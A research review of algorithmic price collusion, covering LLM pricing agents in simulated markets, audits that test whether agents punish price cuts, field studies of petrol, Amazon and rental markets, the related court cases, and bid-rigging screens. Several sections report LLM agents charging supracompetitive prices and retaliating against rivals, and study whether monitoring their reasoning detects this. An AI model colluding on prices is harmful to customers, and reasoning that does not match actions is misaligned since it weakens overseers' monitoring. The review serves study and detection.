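Competing shops may well buy their software from different companies. Fish and colleagues paired a seller using prompt P1 with one using prompt P2 and found that both charged supracompetitive prices. The P1 seller charged more but earned less.

Lee extended this to markets with four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four providers (Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek), with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. Some markets had four copies of one model, some had two copies each of two models, and the rest had one copy of each model. Lee ran each of the 11 combinations 20 times, for 200 periods per run.

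When all four sellers used the same model, the profit index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and about zero for GPT. The GPT sellers earned so little because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away, not because they competed. Mixing models made no significant difference on average. Mixed markets with Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets of the models in them, while those with Claude were less collusive. Only the market with all four models had a significantly lower profit index than the average single-model market. Two GPT sellers were enough to stop any market from settling. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) also found that pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, in a game where firms choose quantities.

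Gemini opened with the highest price and settled at the highest price, but in mixed markets it earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less. Once prices had settled, Gemini cut its own price in response to only about one in five new undercuts. Lee compares this to price leadership, in which one firm keeps the price up and the others profit by staying just below it. Because Gemini did so little to enforce the high price, these markets may not be collusive under Harrington's definition, even though customers pay far more than the competitive price.

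Adding sellers usually lowers the profit index. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026), a separate project from Lee's, tested nine models in markets where all sellers used the same model. With a third seller, the index fell from 0.98 to 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.56 to 0.27 for GPT-5. Most of the smaller open models earned less than the competitive profit with either two or three sellers. Garra added a third seller that picked random prices around 1.47, and the average price of the two P1 sellers fell to 1.325, below that market's competitive price of 1.38. The drop may have occurred because a seller that prices at random can't be deterred, but the third seller also took customers, and Garra had only seven runs per prompt, so the cause is unclear.

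### Cheating in a copied market

In an audit published in October 2026, Tran and Yu force a seller to cheat and then measure how its rival responds, which none of the experiments above does. They stop a running market and copy everything in it, including each seller's history and notes. In one copy, they make a seller cut its price for a single period, either by 10 percent or to the level that maximises its profit in that period. They then let both copies continue.

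Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies of a market could diverge even without a forced cut. Tran and Yu therefore give both copies the same random seeds, the numbers that fix these choices. With no forced cut in either copy, models on their own servers gave the same answer in 94 to 98 percent of calls. Models run through OpenAI's service did so in only 23 to 45 percent, which makes those results noisier but doesn't bias them.

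Suppose both sellers charge 1.81, and Tran and Yu force one down to 1.63 in one copy and leave the other copy untouched. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the first copy and 1.81 in the same period of the untouched one, its response is 1 per unit of the cut. They compare this with the response of a seller that maximises only its current profit. They classify a seller as punishing if its response is larger than this baseline and the cut is not profitable.

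Tran and Yu run three further checks to avoid misreading the results. They include placebos, which are agents that can't be colluding, such as a model told to care only about the current period. They multiply all prices and costs by ten, which should leave the price index unchanged whether sellers compete or collude. They also test agents known to punish price cuts, to confirm that the audit detects them. When they told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with one period at the competitive price, its response was 1.72 per unit and the cut lost money.

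The table gives results for some of the pricing agents. The first four rows show Q-learners and models that only received instructions, and the last three show Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, after further training.

| Agent | Price index | Price index, prices × 10 | Profit index | Response per unit of cut | Does a one-period cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 0.73 | – | 0.86 | 1.30 | No |
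| Qwen3-8B | 1.86 | 0.98 | −0.21 | 0.09 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.23 | Unclear |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.23 | – | 0.27 | 1.01 | Unclear |
| Trained against its own copy | 0.06 | −0.94 | 0.10 | 0.00 | Unclear |
| Trained against a rival that copies its price | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Trained against a rival that cheats | 1.16 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.00 | No |

Of nine models that set prices from instructions alone, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut. It matched a 10 percent cut almost exactly, while a seller maximising current profit would have lowered its price by 0.37 for each unit of the rival's cut. Qwen3-32B also responded by more than this baseline, but it did so in the placebo test too, so Tran and Yu don't count its response as punishment.

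Even the verdict on GPT-5.2 has caveats. Its profits were too noisy to show that the cut lost money, so the verdict is based on the size of its response. Only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues got consistently high prices from the same model, but their runs lasted 300 periods, and prices in two of Tran and Yu's sessions were still falling at period 100.

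Most of the other high prices came from rules that had little to do with the market. Changing the currency unit moved the price index in six of the seven set-ups that used Tran and Yu's own instructions. Qwen3-8B's index went from 1.86 to 0.98, so it would appear to charge far more than the monopoly price in one currency and about the monopoly price in another. The model trained against its own copy shows how this can happen. It had learned to charge its cost plus half a unit. When the cost is 1, that gives 1.50, which is close to the competitive price. With prices multiplied by ten, the cost is 10 and the model charged 10.50, well below the competitive price of 14.73.

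Tran and Yu found the same problem in a trading game where informed traders, who know what an asset is worth, decide how much to order while others trade at random. When there is more random trading, informed traders should order proportionally more, whether they compete or collude. Qwen3-8B hardly changed its orders. On an index of how much the traders order (0 for competition, 1 for a cartel), it scored −5.10 with little random trading and 1.37 with a lot. A detector that used this index would classify nearly the same orders as highly competitive in one market and collusive in the other.

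### Equal profits, different strategies

Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward the actions that earned more, to train Qwen3-0.6B against two scripted rivals. One always copied the model's last price. The other cheated in about half of all periods by pricing 10 to 25 percent below the monopoly price, and stopped for ten periods only if the model started a costly price war.

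After training models against either the copying rival or the cheater, Tran and Yu paired each model with a copy of itself. Both kinds of pair charged almost exactly 2.00, twice the cost, and had a profit index of 0.96, but they responded differently to a price cut. Models that had faced the copying rival ignored a 10 percent cut, and the seller that made it gained 0.39 times the competitive profit for one period. These models had learned not to cut their own prices but had never learned to punish a rival's cut. Models that had faced the cheater matched the cut in full and kept their prices down for several periods, so the cut lost money in the run shown in the table.

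Prices alone can't distinguish these pairs. Both charge 2.00 in nearly every period, which leaves almost no price changes for the regression Fish and colleagues used.

The enforcement is fragile, though. Tran and Yu repeated the training against the cheater with nine seeds, and the pairs enforced their high price in four, two of them only narrowly. With so few seeds, the true share could be anywhere from 14 to 79 percent. Small price cuts are also profitable. A 5 percent cut lowers the price from 2.00 to 1.90, which is closer to the monopoly price of 1.925, so both sellers earn more once the rival matches it.

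None of the nine models learned to respond to cheating with a price war, although this would have stopped the cheater and been profitable. Each tried it at most 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cheat, too rarely to learn that it worked. They instead learned to match the rival's last price, which was in the prompt. Matching also punishes cheating when a model plays against a copy of itself. Q-learners, which try every price, learned to start a price war in 49 of 50 runs, but with 30 times as much experience. The language models were small and their training was short, so larger ones may well find other strategies.

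### Two verdicts on Q-learning

Tran and Yu conclude that Q-learners in the standard market punish cheating. The rival cut its price by 1.30 times as much as the cheater had, and the cheater lost money. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso audited 1,024 pairs and reached the opposite conclusion.

Their measurements hardly conflict. One-period cuts usually lost money in that audit too. Its conclusion is based on the best possible deviation, which was profitable on average and can last as long as the cheater likes. Tran and Yu acknowledge that their test could miss a seller that punishes only large or persistent cuts. It could also miss a seller that punishes a single cut but loses to a patient cheater, as Q-learners seem to do.

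A large response doesn't show that the punishment was severe, either. In the runs of Calvano and colleagues that settled at 1.78, the rival responded to a cut to 1.60 by lowering its own price by 1.33 for each unit of the cut, which is very close to Tran and Yu's figure. This response cost the rival almost nothing. A seller that always maximises current profit would end up at almost the same price with a response of only about 0.4, because it would have been charging much less before the cut. To identify costly punishment in Dorner's sense, an auditor therefore has to look at the rival's price after the cut as well as the size of the change.

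The models that learned to match the cheater's price also raise their prices after a forced price rise, as a simple copying rule would, whereas most Q-learners cut theirs.

The conclusion about Q-learning doesn't hold in other markets, either. In the trading game, Q-learners restrained their trading almost as much as a cartel would, but their rivals never reacted to a deviation, and deviating was profitable. Tran and Yu attribute the restraint to a learning bias. Random trading sometimes makes a large order look unprofitable, and the program then stops trying it.

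### What the written reasoning reveals

A language model's reasoning might show that it plans to punish price cuts, but a search for suspicious words would also flag many agents that do nothing to enforce collusion. In Tran and Yu's experiments, GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses, and it did retaliate. Other models wrote about them in up to 16 percent of their responses but never retaliated. When Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B traders send one message per period, 79 to 84 percent of the messages proposed acting together, but no trader threatened the others or responded when one deviated.

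In their September 2026 study, Lee and Park examined whether nine language models' written reasoning matched their pricing over runs of 300 rounds. In the two-seller markets, another language model read the reasoning and listed every claim about cause and effect, such as that the rival's price affects the seller's own. Lee and Park then scored, from 0 to 1, how well these claims matched statistical tests of which past values (prices, sales or profits) helped to predict later ones. In the three-seller markets, they compared the rivals each seller mentioned with the rivals whose past prices helped to predict that seller's prices.

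If collusive models hid what they were doing, they should have low match scores. In the two-seller markets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest profit index (0.98) and a low match score (0.68), but GPT-5 had the second-highest profit index (0.56) and the best match score (0.94). Across the nine models, the rank correlation between profit index and match score was −0.30 and not significant (p = 0.43). With only nine models, a correlation would need a magnitude of about 0.7 to be significant, so a moderate relationship is still possible. With three sellers, the correlation was 0.25, also not significant.

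Lee and Park also compared the tone of the reasoning with the prices. They classified each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral from its wording, and each price by whether it was above or below the rival's last price. The two Claude models' wording closely matched their pricing, and they priced cooperatively when they wrote about cooperating. The open models used no cooperative language.

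Lee and Park conclude that monitoring the reasoning is not enough to detect collusion. This seems right, but their experiment doesn't measure how well such monitoring would work. A match score measures whether a model describes its own pricing accurately, and an accurate description of how to keep prices high would be easy to flag. They concede that a regulator could identify coordination from the Claude models' reasoning alone. Since most of the open models priced below the competitive level and wrote nothing cooperative, a monitor that looked for cooperative wording might have done fairly well on these nine models, though it would have missed Mistral 7B, which priced slightly above the competitive level. Nobody has reported the error rates of such a monitor on these runs. More discouragingly, Riemer and colleagues report that when language models rated the reasoning for signs of collusion,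 their scores did not track the sellers' prices. Such findings are one reason researchers also examine internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer.

The measures of behaviour have weaknesses too. If two sellers both charge the monopoly price of 1.92 in every round, Lee and Park would classify them as neutral, because neither ever prices above or below the other. The statistical tests need prices that move. In one three-seller run, Sonnet 4.5 sellers mentioned all their rivals, but only one of the six possible links showed up in the prices. The reasoning may have been inaccurate, or the prices may have been too steady for the other links to appear. Forcing a price cut in a copy of that market would help show which explanation is right.

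## What evidence is there of algorithmic collusion in real markets?

Economists can't copy a real market, force a price cut in the copy and watch how the rival responds. They usually see prices and sometimes sales, but rarely the pricing software, and often they don't know which sellers use it. They have to work out who adopted it and when, find comparable sellers who didn't, and check whether better demand forecasts or faster price changes, rather than collusion, could explain any difference in prices.

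Who supplies the software also matters. In most of the simulations, each seller runs its own program, which learns from its own experience. Real sellers may instead get their prices from a shared vendor that holds data on all of them. That vendor could coordinate prices without any program learning to do so. Most of the lawsuits concern shared vendors.

### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) is the field study closest to the simulations. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but the dates when stations adopted it are unknown, so Assad and colleagues inferred them from sudden changes in how a station priced, such as how often it changed its price and how quickly it reacted to rivals. Most of these changes happened around 2017, which suggests that the method mostly finds real adoptions.

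A station might adopt software because its local market is changing, in which case its margins could have risen without the software. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters to predict adoption by each station, since headquarters is unlikely to base its decision on one town. They found that adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted.

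In a 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues estimated that margins rose 28 percent in two-station markets where both stations adopted algorithmic pricing, and did not change where only one did. Margins are a small part of the price of petrol. If a station earned 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, a 28 percent higher margin would add about 2 cents, or less than 2 percent, to the price.

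Better forecasting doesn't explain this pattern well, because a station without competitors should benefit from good forecasts too. Faster reactions are harder to rule out. A station counts as an adopter partly because it started to react faster, so the study can't easily separate the effect of learning from that of speed. The higher margins also might not come from two independent programs if both stations in a town bought from the same software company. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses the possibility that such a company acts as the hub of a cartel among its customers.

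### Repricing on Amazon

Many sellers on Amazon use repricing tools, which typically follow rules that a person has chosen. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff compares prices before and after sellers start using these tools. The sellers cut their prices by 16.93 percent, and market prices fell by 9.67 percent. Some of this drop may have happened without the software, since a seller has more reason to buy a repricing tool when competition is increasing.

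Vendors responded to these price wars with "resetting" strategies. Suppose two shops sell the same phone case, and their programs undercut each other by a cent at a time until the price reaches $15. One shop then adds a rule that raises its price to $20 every night. The other shop's program, still set to stay a cent below its rival, moves up to $19.99, and the undercutting starts again. Musolff found that in markets with fewer than six serious competitors, such strategies eventually raised both competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4 percent.

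If one market went through both changes, they would roughly cancel out, because 0.9033 × 1.114 is 1.006. The two estimates come from different sets of markets, so this is only a rough comparison. Musolff's model suggests that average prices over a cycle will reach the monopoly level, but he reports that cycles are still fairly rare, even among products where at least one merchant uses a repricing tool.

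This is good evidence that pricing software can lead rivals to higher prices, but people designed the resetting strategy for this purpose, so it is not evidence that the software learned to do this on its own.

Software that does learn might even lower prices. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, simulate sellers whose programs choose both prices and advertising bids. When customers find it hard to search, the programs can learn to bid less for advertising, which cuts costs and brings prices below the competitive level. Data from Amazon fit this prediction, but Zhao and Berman infer the use of algorithms from correlated prices. Sellers whose costs move together, or who collude without software, would also have correlated prices, so the data are weak evidence about algorithms.

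### Fast and slow retailers

Even sellers that don't collude may charge more when one of them can change prices faster. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly online prices for allergy drugs at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. They inferred each retailer's pricing technology from the timing of its price changes. Two retailers changed prices at all hours, one changed them once a day, and two changed them almost only in the early hours of Sunday.

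The fast retailers appeared to respond to price changes by the slow ones. When one of the Sunday retailers changed the price of a drug, the fastest retailer made 0.77 more price changes to that drug over the next three days than in weeks without such a change, on top of an average of 5.7. The second-fastest made 0.32 more, on top of 0.9. Neither showed a similar rise beforehand, which makes a common cost increase a less likely explanation.

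For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10 percent more than the fastest one, and the Sunday retailers about 30 percent more. Shipping costs, convenience or customer loyalty could account for part of these gaps. Brown and MacKay propose that speed matters too. Suppose that in the standard two-seller market, one seller has to keep its price for a week while the other can respond at once. The slow seller knows that the fast one will pick its best reply to any price, so it gains less from pricing low. Its most profitable price is about 1.635, and the fast seller's best reply is about 1.543, both above the competitive price of 1.473. The slow seller earns 0.237 and the fast one 0.293, compared with a competitive profit of 0.223. The average price index is 0.26, although neither seller punishes the other.

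Brown and MacKay fitted a richer version of this model to their data. It implied that average prices were 5 percent higher, and profits 10 percent higher, than if all five retailers had set prices at the same time. These figures come from a simulation, so they depend on the demand model and on the assumption that retailers compete. Their later paper, *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, shows that one fast firm committed to a fixed rule can push prices above the competitive level even if its rival cares only about current profit. When they simulated a rival that learns, prices quickly reached the same outcome. An investigator who found a learning program in such a market could easily blame the seller using it instead of the seller with the fixed rule.

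Speed could also explain the German results. Brown and MacKay note that margins rising only when both stations adopt pricing algorithms would fit either collusion or both stations having committed to automatic rules. In their model, sellers whose rules depend on each other's prices can keep prices as high as full collusion would, without a scheme of cooperation and punishment.

### Landlords who share a vendor

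The largest body of evidence on shared pricing software concerns American apartments. RealPage sells programs that recommend rents to building managers, who reportedly accept 80 to 90 percent of the recommendations. The company's own documents describe using pooled, anonymised rent data to estimate how strongly demand responds to price. This could be harmless, depending on which response is estimated. A landlord who raises the rent alone loses tenants to neighbouring buildings, but far fewer tenants leave if all the neighbours raise rents together. Software that set each building's rent using the response to a joint increase would recommend coordinated rents, even if nobody had designed it to.

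Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied 37,216 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They searched archived industry surveys, press releases and social media by hand to identify managers who had adopted pricing software. By 2019, these adopters managed 34 percent of the apartments. Until the end of 2017, nearly all adopters used either RealPage's YieldStar or LRO, a rival product that RealPage then bought.

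Higher rents alone could mean that the software detects a boom sooner than a human manager does. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore worked out how better forecasting and joint pricing would each affect rents and occupancy.

| | Better forecasts in a downturn | Better forecasts in a boom | Joint pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters' rents compared with non-adopters' | Lower | Higher | Same or higher |
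| Adopters' occupancy compared with non-adopters' | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Adopters' rents as more neighbours adopt | Fall | Rise | Rise |
| Adopters' occupancy as more neighbours adopt | Falls | Rises | Falls |

The comparison with non-adopters supports the explanation that the software improved forecasting. Adopters charged about 4 percent less than similar non-adopting buildings in 2009, during the recession, and about 3 percent more in 2015. When Calder-Wang and Kim predicted adoption from how common the software was in the other cities where a manager operated, the estimated gap in 2009 grew to 16 percent. The size of that gap is therefore uncertain, but both estimates show adopters charging less.

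Comparing neighbourhoods suggests joint pricing. If all of a YieldStar building's neighbours used YieldStar, rather than none, its rents would be about 4 percent higher and its occupancy 4 percentage points lower. For LRO, rents would be about 7 percent higher and occupancy 5.6 points lower. One product's local share had no significant effect on buildings using the other. Better forecasting can't move rents and occupancy in opposite directions in this model, but higher costs in neighbourhoods with many adopters could.

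Calder-Wang and Kim then tested the two explanations against each other in ten cities. They estimated how renters choose between apartments. Given those estimates, each theory of how landlords set rents implies a markup for every apartment, and subtracting the markup from the rent leaves the implied cost. If a theory is right, the implied costs shouldn't depend on how many similar buildings are nearby, because those buildings affect what a landlord can charge but not what it costs to run the apartment.

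In the data from 2009 to 2017, joint pricing among users of the same product fitted better than separate pricing. The test statistics in the paper's table are 2.2 for LRO and 2.8 for RealPage, both above the significance threshold of 1.96. There was no significant evidence of joint pricing between users of the two products, or of full joint pricing among all users after the merger. The standard errors come from only 50 resamplings, which is few for a result as close to the threshold as LRO's. The test also compares only two theories, so the one that fits better can still be wrong.

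Joint pricing added an estimated $24.90 a month to an average rent of $1,798 in 2019, a small increase of 1.4 percent. Over 4.2 million apartments, this comes to about $1.25 billion a year, although Calder-Wang and Kim give $1.5 billion. Such estimates depend heavily on the model. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), which built on an earlier version of the same research, put the average cost at $70 a month.

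A PYMNTS article argues that limited capacity can explain why the newer figure is so small. When buildings are nearly full, they can't take in many tenants who leave a more expensive building nearby, so landlords have less to gain from coordinating. Landlords may also leave an apartment empty for a while in case demand picks up, so some vacancies that look like a cartel holding back supply may be ordinary caution. Such caution doesn't readily explain why occupancy falls as more nearby buildings use the same product.

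Sharing information can also change rents without collusion, because landlords who know more about demand will set different prices even if they compete. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are developing a test to distinguish the two. They calculate which costs could explain the observed rents if landlords competed, however much information they had. Rents that no plausible cost could explain would need another explanation, such as the threat of punishment.

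Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software and don't claim to have detected an act of coordination. Joint pricing could come from learning, from a deliberate instruction in the code, or from a statistical mistake that makes renters look less sensitive to price than they are. In the terms used earlier, they have evidence about the outcome but not about enforcement or agreement.

### What courts and enforcers have established

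Tenants began suing RealPage and its customers in 2022. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that it had run an unlawful scheme to reduce competition among landlords. RealPage and the department reached a proposed settlement in November 2025, in which the company admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to stop using competing landlords' nonpublic data to calculate rents, and to train its models on nonpublic data only if the data is at least 12 months old. In the tenants' case, a group of property companies agreed in 2025 to pay more than $141 million, also without a court finding that they had colluded.

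Before these settlements, judges had to decide which legal standard applied to the alleged arrangement. If competitors simply agree on prices, American courts condemn the agreement without proof of harm. Under the more lenient "rule of reason", plaintiffs have to show that it harmed competition. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains that the judge in the RealPage case chose the rule of reason because the landlords had started using the software at different times, hadn't communicated directly and had kept some control over their prices, and because the alleged scheme had no enforcement mechanism.

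The lack of an enforcement mechanism is not very reassuring, because a vendor that recommends every landlord's rent can keep rents up without threats as long as most managers accept its recommendations.

In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the defendants in *Gibson v. Cendyn*. Guests of Las Vegas hotels had sued over pricing software that several hotels licensed from the same company. The court held that these licences did not restrain trade merely because competitors had bought the same software. By then the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with each other, and they didn't allege that the software shared one hotel's confidential data with another. The ruling is therefore of little help in judging software that pools such data.

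The Third Circuit ruled on 29 July 2026 in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, a similar case about casino hotels in Atlantic City. In both cases, trial judges had dismissed the suit on the basis of the complaint alone. The appeals courts considered whether the allegations were sufficient in law, and neither made a finding about how the hotels had set their prices. A 2026 lawsuit concerns petrol-pricing software, and its claims are also allegations.

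McQuade (2025) argues that existing antitrust law doesn't adequately cover arrangements like RealPage's and that new legislation is needed. In 2025, California passed a law on agreements in restraint of trade that use a common pricing algorithm, and New York passed one on landlords who use software that coordinates rents. Both laws target shared software, so they do little about separate programs that learn to keep prices high.

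### Are there any labelled cases?

No court or competition authority is known to have found that independent pricing programs learned to collude on their own. In the closest confirmed cases, people agreed not to compete on price and then used software to carry out the agreement. In 2015, an online poster seller pleaded guilty in the United States to using algorithms to fix prices on Amazon with other sellers. In 2016, the British competition authority found that two other poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, had agreed not to undercut each other and had used repricing software to do it. These cases are useful examples of illegal agreements, but they don't show what prices look like when programs learn to collude. The same is true of the convicted bid-rigging cartels that researchers have used to train many detectors.

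The field studies don't provide reliable labels either. The German study estimates an average effect across many towns, so it doesn't show whether the two stations in any particular town colluded. Calder-Wang and Kim's test likewise applies to all users of a product together, not to individual buildings. A researcher could label every two-station town where both stations adopted algorithmic pricing as collusive and every other town as competitive, but some labels would be wrong. Suppose one label in five is wrong in each group and the groups are equally large. Even a perfect detector would then have a measured accuracy of only 80 percent and an AUROC of 0.80. A detector that recognised adoption instead of collusion could score higher.

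A settlement doesn't show whether a market should be labelled collusive or competitive, because defendants may have settled to avoid the cost of a trial. A dismissal doesn't show that the sellers competed, either. In *Gibson*, for example, the legal question didn't depend on how high the hotels' prices were.

The rental data also show that a detector can fail within the market it was built for. Suppose an authority used data from 2015 to build a detector that flags software whose users charge more than similar buildings. The detector would clear the same software in 2009, because its users charged less during the recession. Yet for 2009 to 2017 as a whole, the test for joint pricing favoured coordination, and Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing would have added $13.60 a month to rents in 2009. On that estimate, the software's quicker response to falling demand hid the effect of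 coordination, and a detector would have to account for demand to find that effect.

Detectors that look for punishment may miss collusion through shared software. Two landlords who accept recommendations from the same program may never react to each other, so forcing one to deviate could trigger no punishment even if the program sets their rents jointly. An investigator would learn more by checking whether the program uses the demand for one building or for the whole group, which requires access to its code or data.

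## What can be detected from prices and bids alone?

Competition authorities rarely see a firm's pricing software, but they can collect its prices, and in public tenders they can often see the losing bids too. Screens, which check such data for signs of collusion, rarely prove a breach of the law, according to the OECD's *Data screening tools in competition investigations* (2022). Authorities have still become more interested in them, partly because leniency applications, in which a firm reports its own cartel in return for a lower fine, fell by 64 percent worldwide between 2015 and 2020.

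### Traces that cartels leave

Harrington and Imhof divide the evidence in market data into collusive markers, structural breaks and anomalies.

A collusive marker is a pattern that fits collusion better than competition. Examples include steady prices and prices well above those in similar markets elsewhere. Some cartels also produce a V-shaped price curve. The price of citric acid, for example, fell steeply before a cartel formed and then climbed gradually. Cartels that sell to industrial buyers often raise prices slowly like this, probably to avoid suspicion.

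A structural break is an abrupt change in the process that generates prices. When a cartel of drug suppliers in Mexico collapsed, the price the public health service paid for insulin went from high and stable to much lower and more variable. In Japan, the winning bids for road-paving contracts switched back and forth between two levels. In 123 of 139 tenders, the winning bid was between 91 and 95 percent of the highest bid allowed, and in the other 16 it was the lowest bid allowed. Apparently the cartel had either broken down for those 16 contracts or faced bidders from outside it.

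An anomaly is a pattern that competition can't easily explain. Some milk suppliers in Ohio bid less to supply schools farther from their plants, although delivery cost them more, because they were colluding near their plants but competing with outsiders farther away. A subtler anomaly appears in thousands of Japanese public tenders, where bids were rarely very close to the lowest rival bid. If bidders can count on such a gap, the lowest bidder could bid slightly more and still win, so a firm competing for profit would raise its bid.

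Most of these patterns can also have innocent causes, such as a jump in the price of a raw material.

### Two screens and a sham tender

Two of the most common screens for tenders are the coefficient of variation and the relative distance:

$$CV = \frac{s}{\bar b} \qquad RD = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{s_{\text{losing}}}$$

Here $\bar b$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of all bids in the tender, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the lowest and second-lowest bids, and $s_{\text{losing}}$ is the standard deviation of the losing bids. This coefficient measures how much bids for the same contract differ, whereas the frozen perch screen measured how much one price varied over time.

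| Bids | Coefficient of variation | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 104, 109, 115 | 0.061 | 0.73 |
| 100, 106, 106.5, 107 | 0.031 | 12 |

In the top row, the bids have a mean of 107 and a standard deviation of 6.48. The two lowest bids are 4 apart, and the losing bids have a standard deviation of 5.51. Bids might look like this if each firm had worked out its own costs and bid accordingly.

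The bottom row looks like a tender in which the firms have agreed that the one bidding 100 will win. The others need to lose, so they bid safely above 100. They don't expect to do the work at those prices, so their bids needn't reflect their different costs and can end up close together. The See-Gaster cartel, a group of road builders in eastern Switzerland, generally kept the losing bids at least 2 to 3 percent above the chosen winner's. In a real rigged tender that Harrington and Imhof describe, the gap between the two lowest bids was six to ten times as large as the gaps between neighbouring losing bids, and the relative distance was 4.97.

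Harrington and Imhof argue that a cartel that knows about these screens can weaken most of them but not defeat them, because it has to raise prices to make any money. Their argument is convincing for screens based on the price level, but a cartel can rearrange its losing bids without losing any money. If it bid 100, 104, 109 and 115, it would look just like the competitive tender.

### Learning from a convicted cartel

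An authority can choose the cut-offs for its screens by hand or let an algorithm find them in past cases. Wallimann, Imhof and Huber (2020), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels*, start with the Swiss canton of Ticino, where all the road builders rigged every public tender from January 1999 to March 2005. They label 149 tenders from this period as collusive and 33 later ones as competitive. The coefficient of variation of the bids averaged 0.033 in the collusive tenders and 0.095 in the competitive ones.

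Wallimann and colleagues calculate nine screens for each tender and use 75 percent of the data to train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, in this case 1,000. Each tree sorts tenders by a series of cut-offs, such as whether the coefficient of variation is below 0.06, chosen to separate collusive tenders from competitive ones. Each tree uses a different random sample of the tenders and a random selection of screens at each step, so the trees make different mistakes. The forest classifies each tender by majority vote. They then test it on the other 25 percent of tenders and average the results over 100 random splits.

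The forest classified 83.5 percent of the tenders correctly, and an older rule by Imhof, Karagök and Rutz classified 84.8 percent correctly. The rule flags a tender if its coefficient of variation is below 0.06 and its relative distance is above 1. Both methods had an advantage. The rule's cut-offs came partly from the Ticino case, and random splitting put tenders from the same cartel in both the forest's training and test data, so the forest's result is weak evidence of its accuracy in other markets.

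Both methods have trouble when the cartel doesn't include every bidder. Suppose an outsider bids 120 in the sham tender above. The coefficient of variation rises to 0.068 and the relative distance falls to 0.89, so the simple rule no longer flags the tender. Wallimann and colleagues therefore calculate each screen for every group of three or four bids, and give the forest the mean, median, minimum and maximum across the groups. The five bids in the example form five groups of four. The group without the outsider still has a coefficient of 0.031, the minimum across the five groups, and a relative distance of 12, the maximum.

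To test this, they added simulated competitive bids to the Ticino cartel's tenders. For example, if a bid in a competitive tender was 8 percent above that tender's average, they could add a bid 8 percent above the average of a collusive tender. The table shows the share of all tenders that each method classified correctly.

| Outsiders added to each collusive tender | Simple rule | Forest, screens for all bids together | Forest, group screens added |
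|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.8% | 83.5% | 83.0% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| 3 | 57.6% | 78.2% | 81.7% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 75.8% | 86.1% |

With five outsiders, the simple rule missed 85 percent of the collusive tenders. The group screens did better with five outsiders than with none, even though outsiders should make a cartel harder to detect. This may be partly because of tender size. Collusive and competitive tenders both originally averaged between six and seven bids, but the simulation added bids only to the collusive ones. Seven bids form 35 groups of four, while twelve form 495, and the lowest coefficient among 495 groups will tend to be smaller even if nobody colludes. The forest may therefore have learned in part to recognise big tenders. The simulated outsiders also price unrealistically. Their bids are centred on the cartel's average, although the cartel had raised prices by about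 30 percent and a real competitor could have bid far less.

Wallimann and colleagues also used real tenders from See-Gaster and from a cartel in the canton of Graubünden. When the cartel included every bidder, the forest with group screens was right 82 percent of the time. For tenders with at least two cartel members and some outsiders, it was right only 64.5 percent of the time, and 61.2 percent without the group screens. The simulation did not include the way real cartels react to outsiders. The See-Gaster firms decided at their meetings which contracts to leave open to competition, and they had less reason to collude when many outsiders were bidding.

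Screens have nevertheless uncovered a cartel. The Swiss Competition Commission opened the See-Gaster investigation in 2013 mainly because of a statistical analysis of bids, and in 2016 it fined the firms more than 5 million francs. The analysis had pointed to six of the eight firms involved. Of the two it missed, one hadn't bid in any of the tenders analysed and the other had bid in too few suspicious ones.

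Usually nobody finds out whether a flag was right. In *On suspicious tracks*, Wallimann and Sticher (2023) trained similar models on the three Swiss cartels and applied them to 1,818 tenders of the Swiss Federal Railways. They flagged between 2.6 and 10.9 percent of the tenders, depending on the method and on how high a probability of collusion they required. They didn't know which of the tenders, if any, were rigged, so they couldn't calculate a false-positive rate.

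### Power stations in Italy

*Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Proz and Huber, 2025) applies the same approach to electricity. Italian producers sell most of their power a day ahead. Close to delivery, the grid operator buys any shortfall from plants that can start quickly, usually at a higher price. Producers who hold back power from the day-ahead market can create extra demand in this balancing market.

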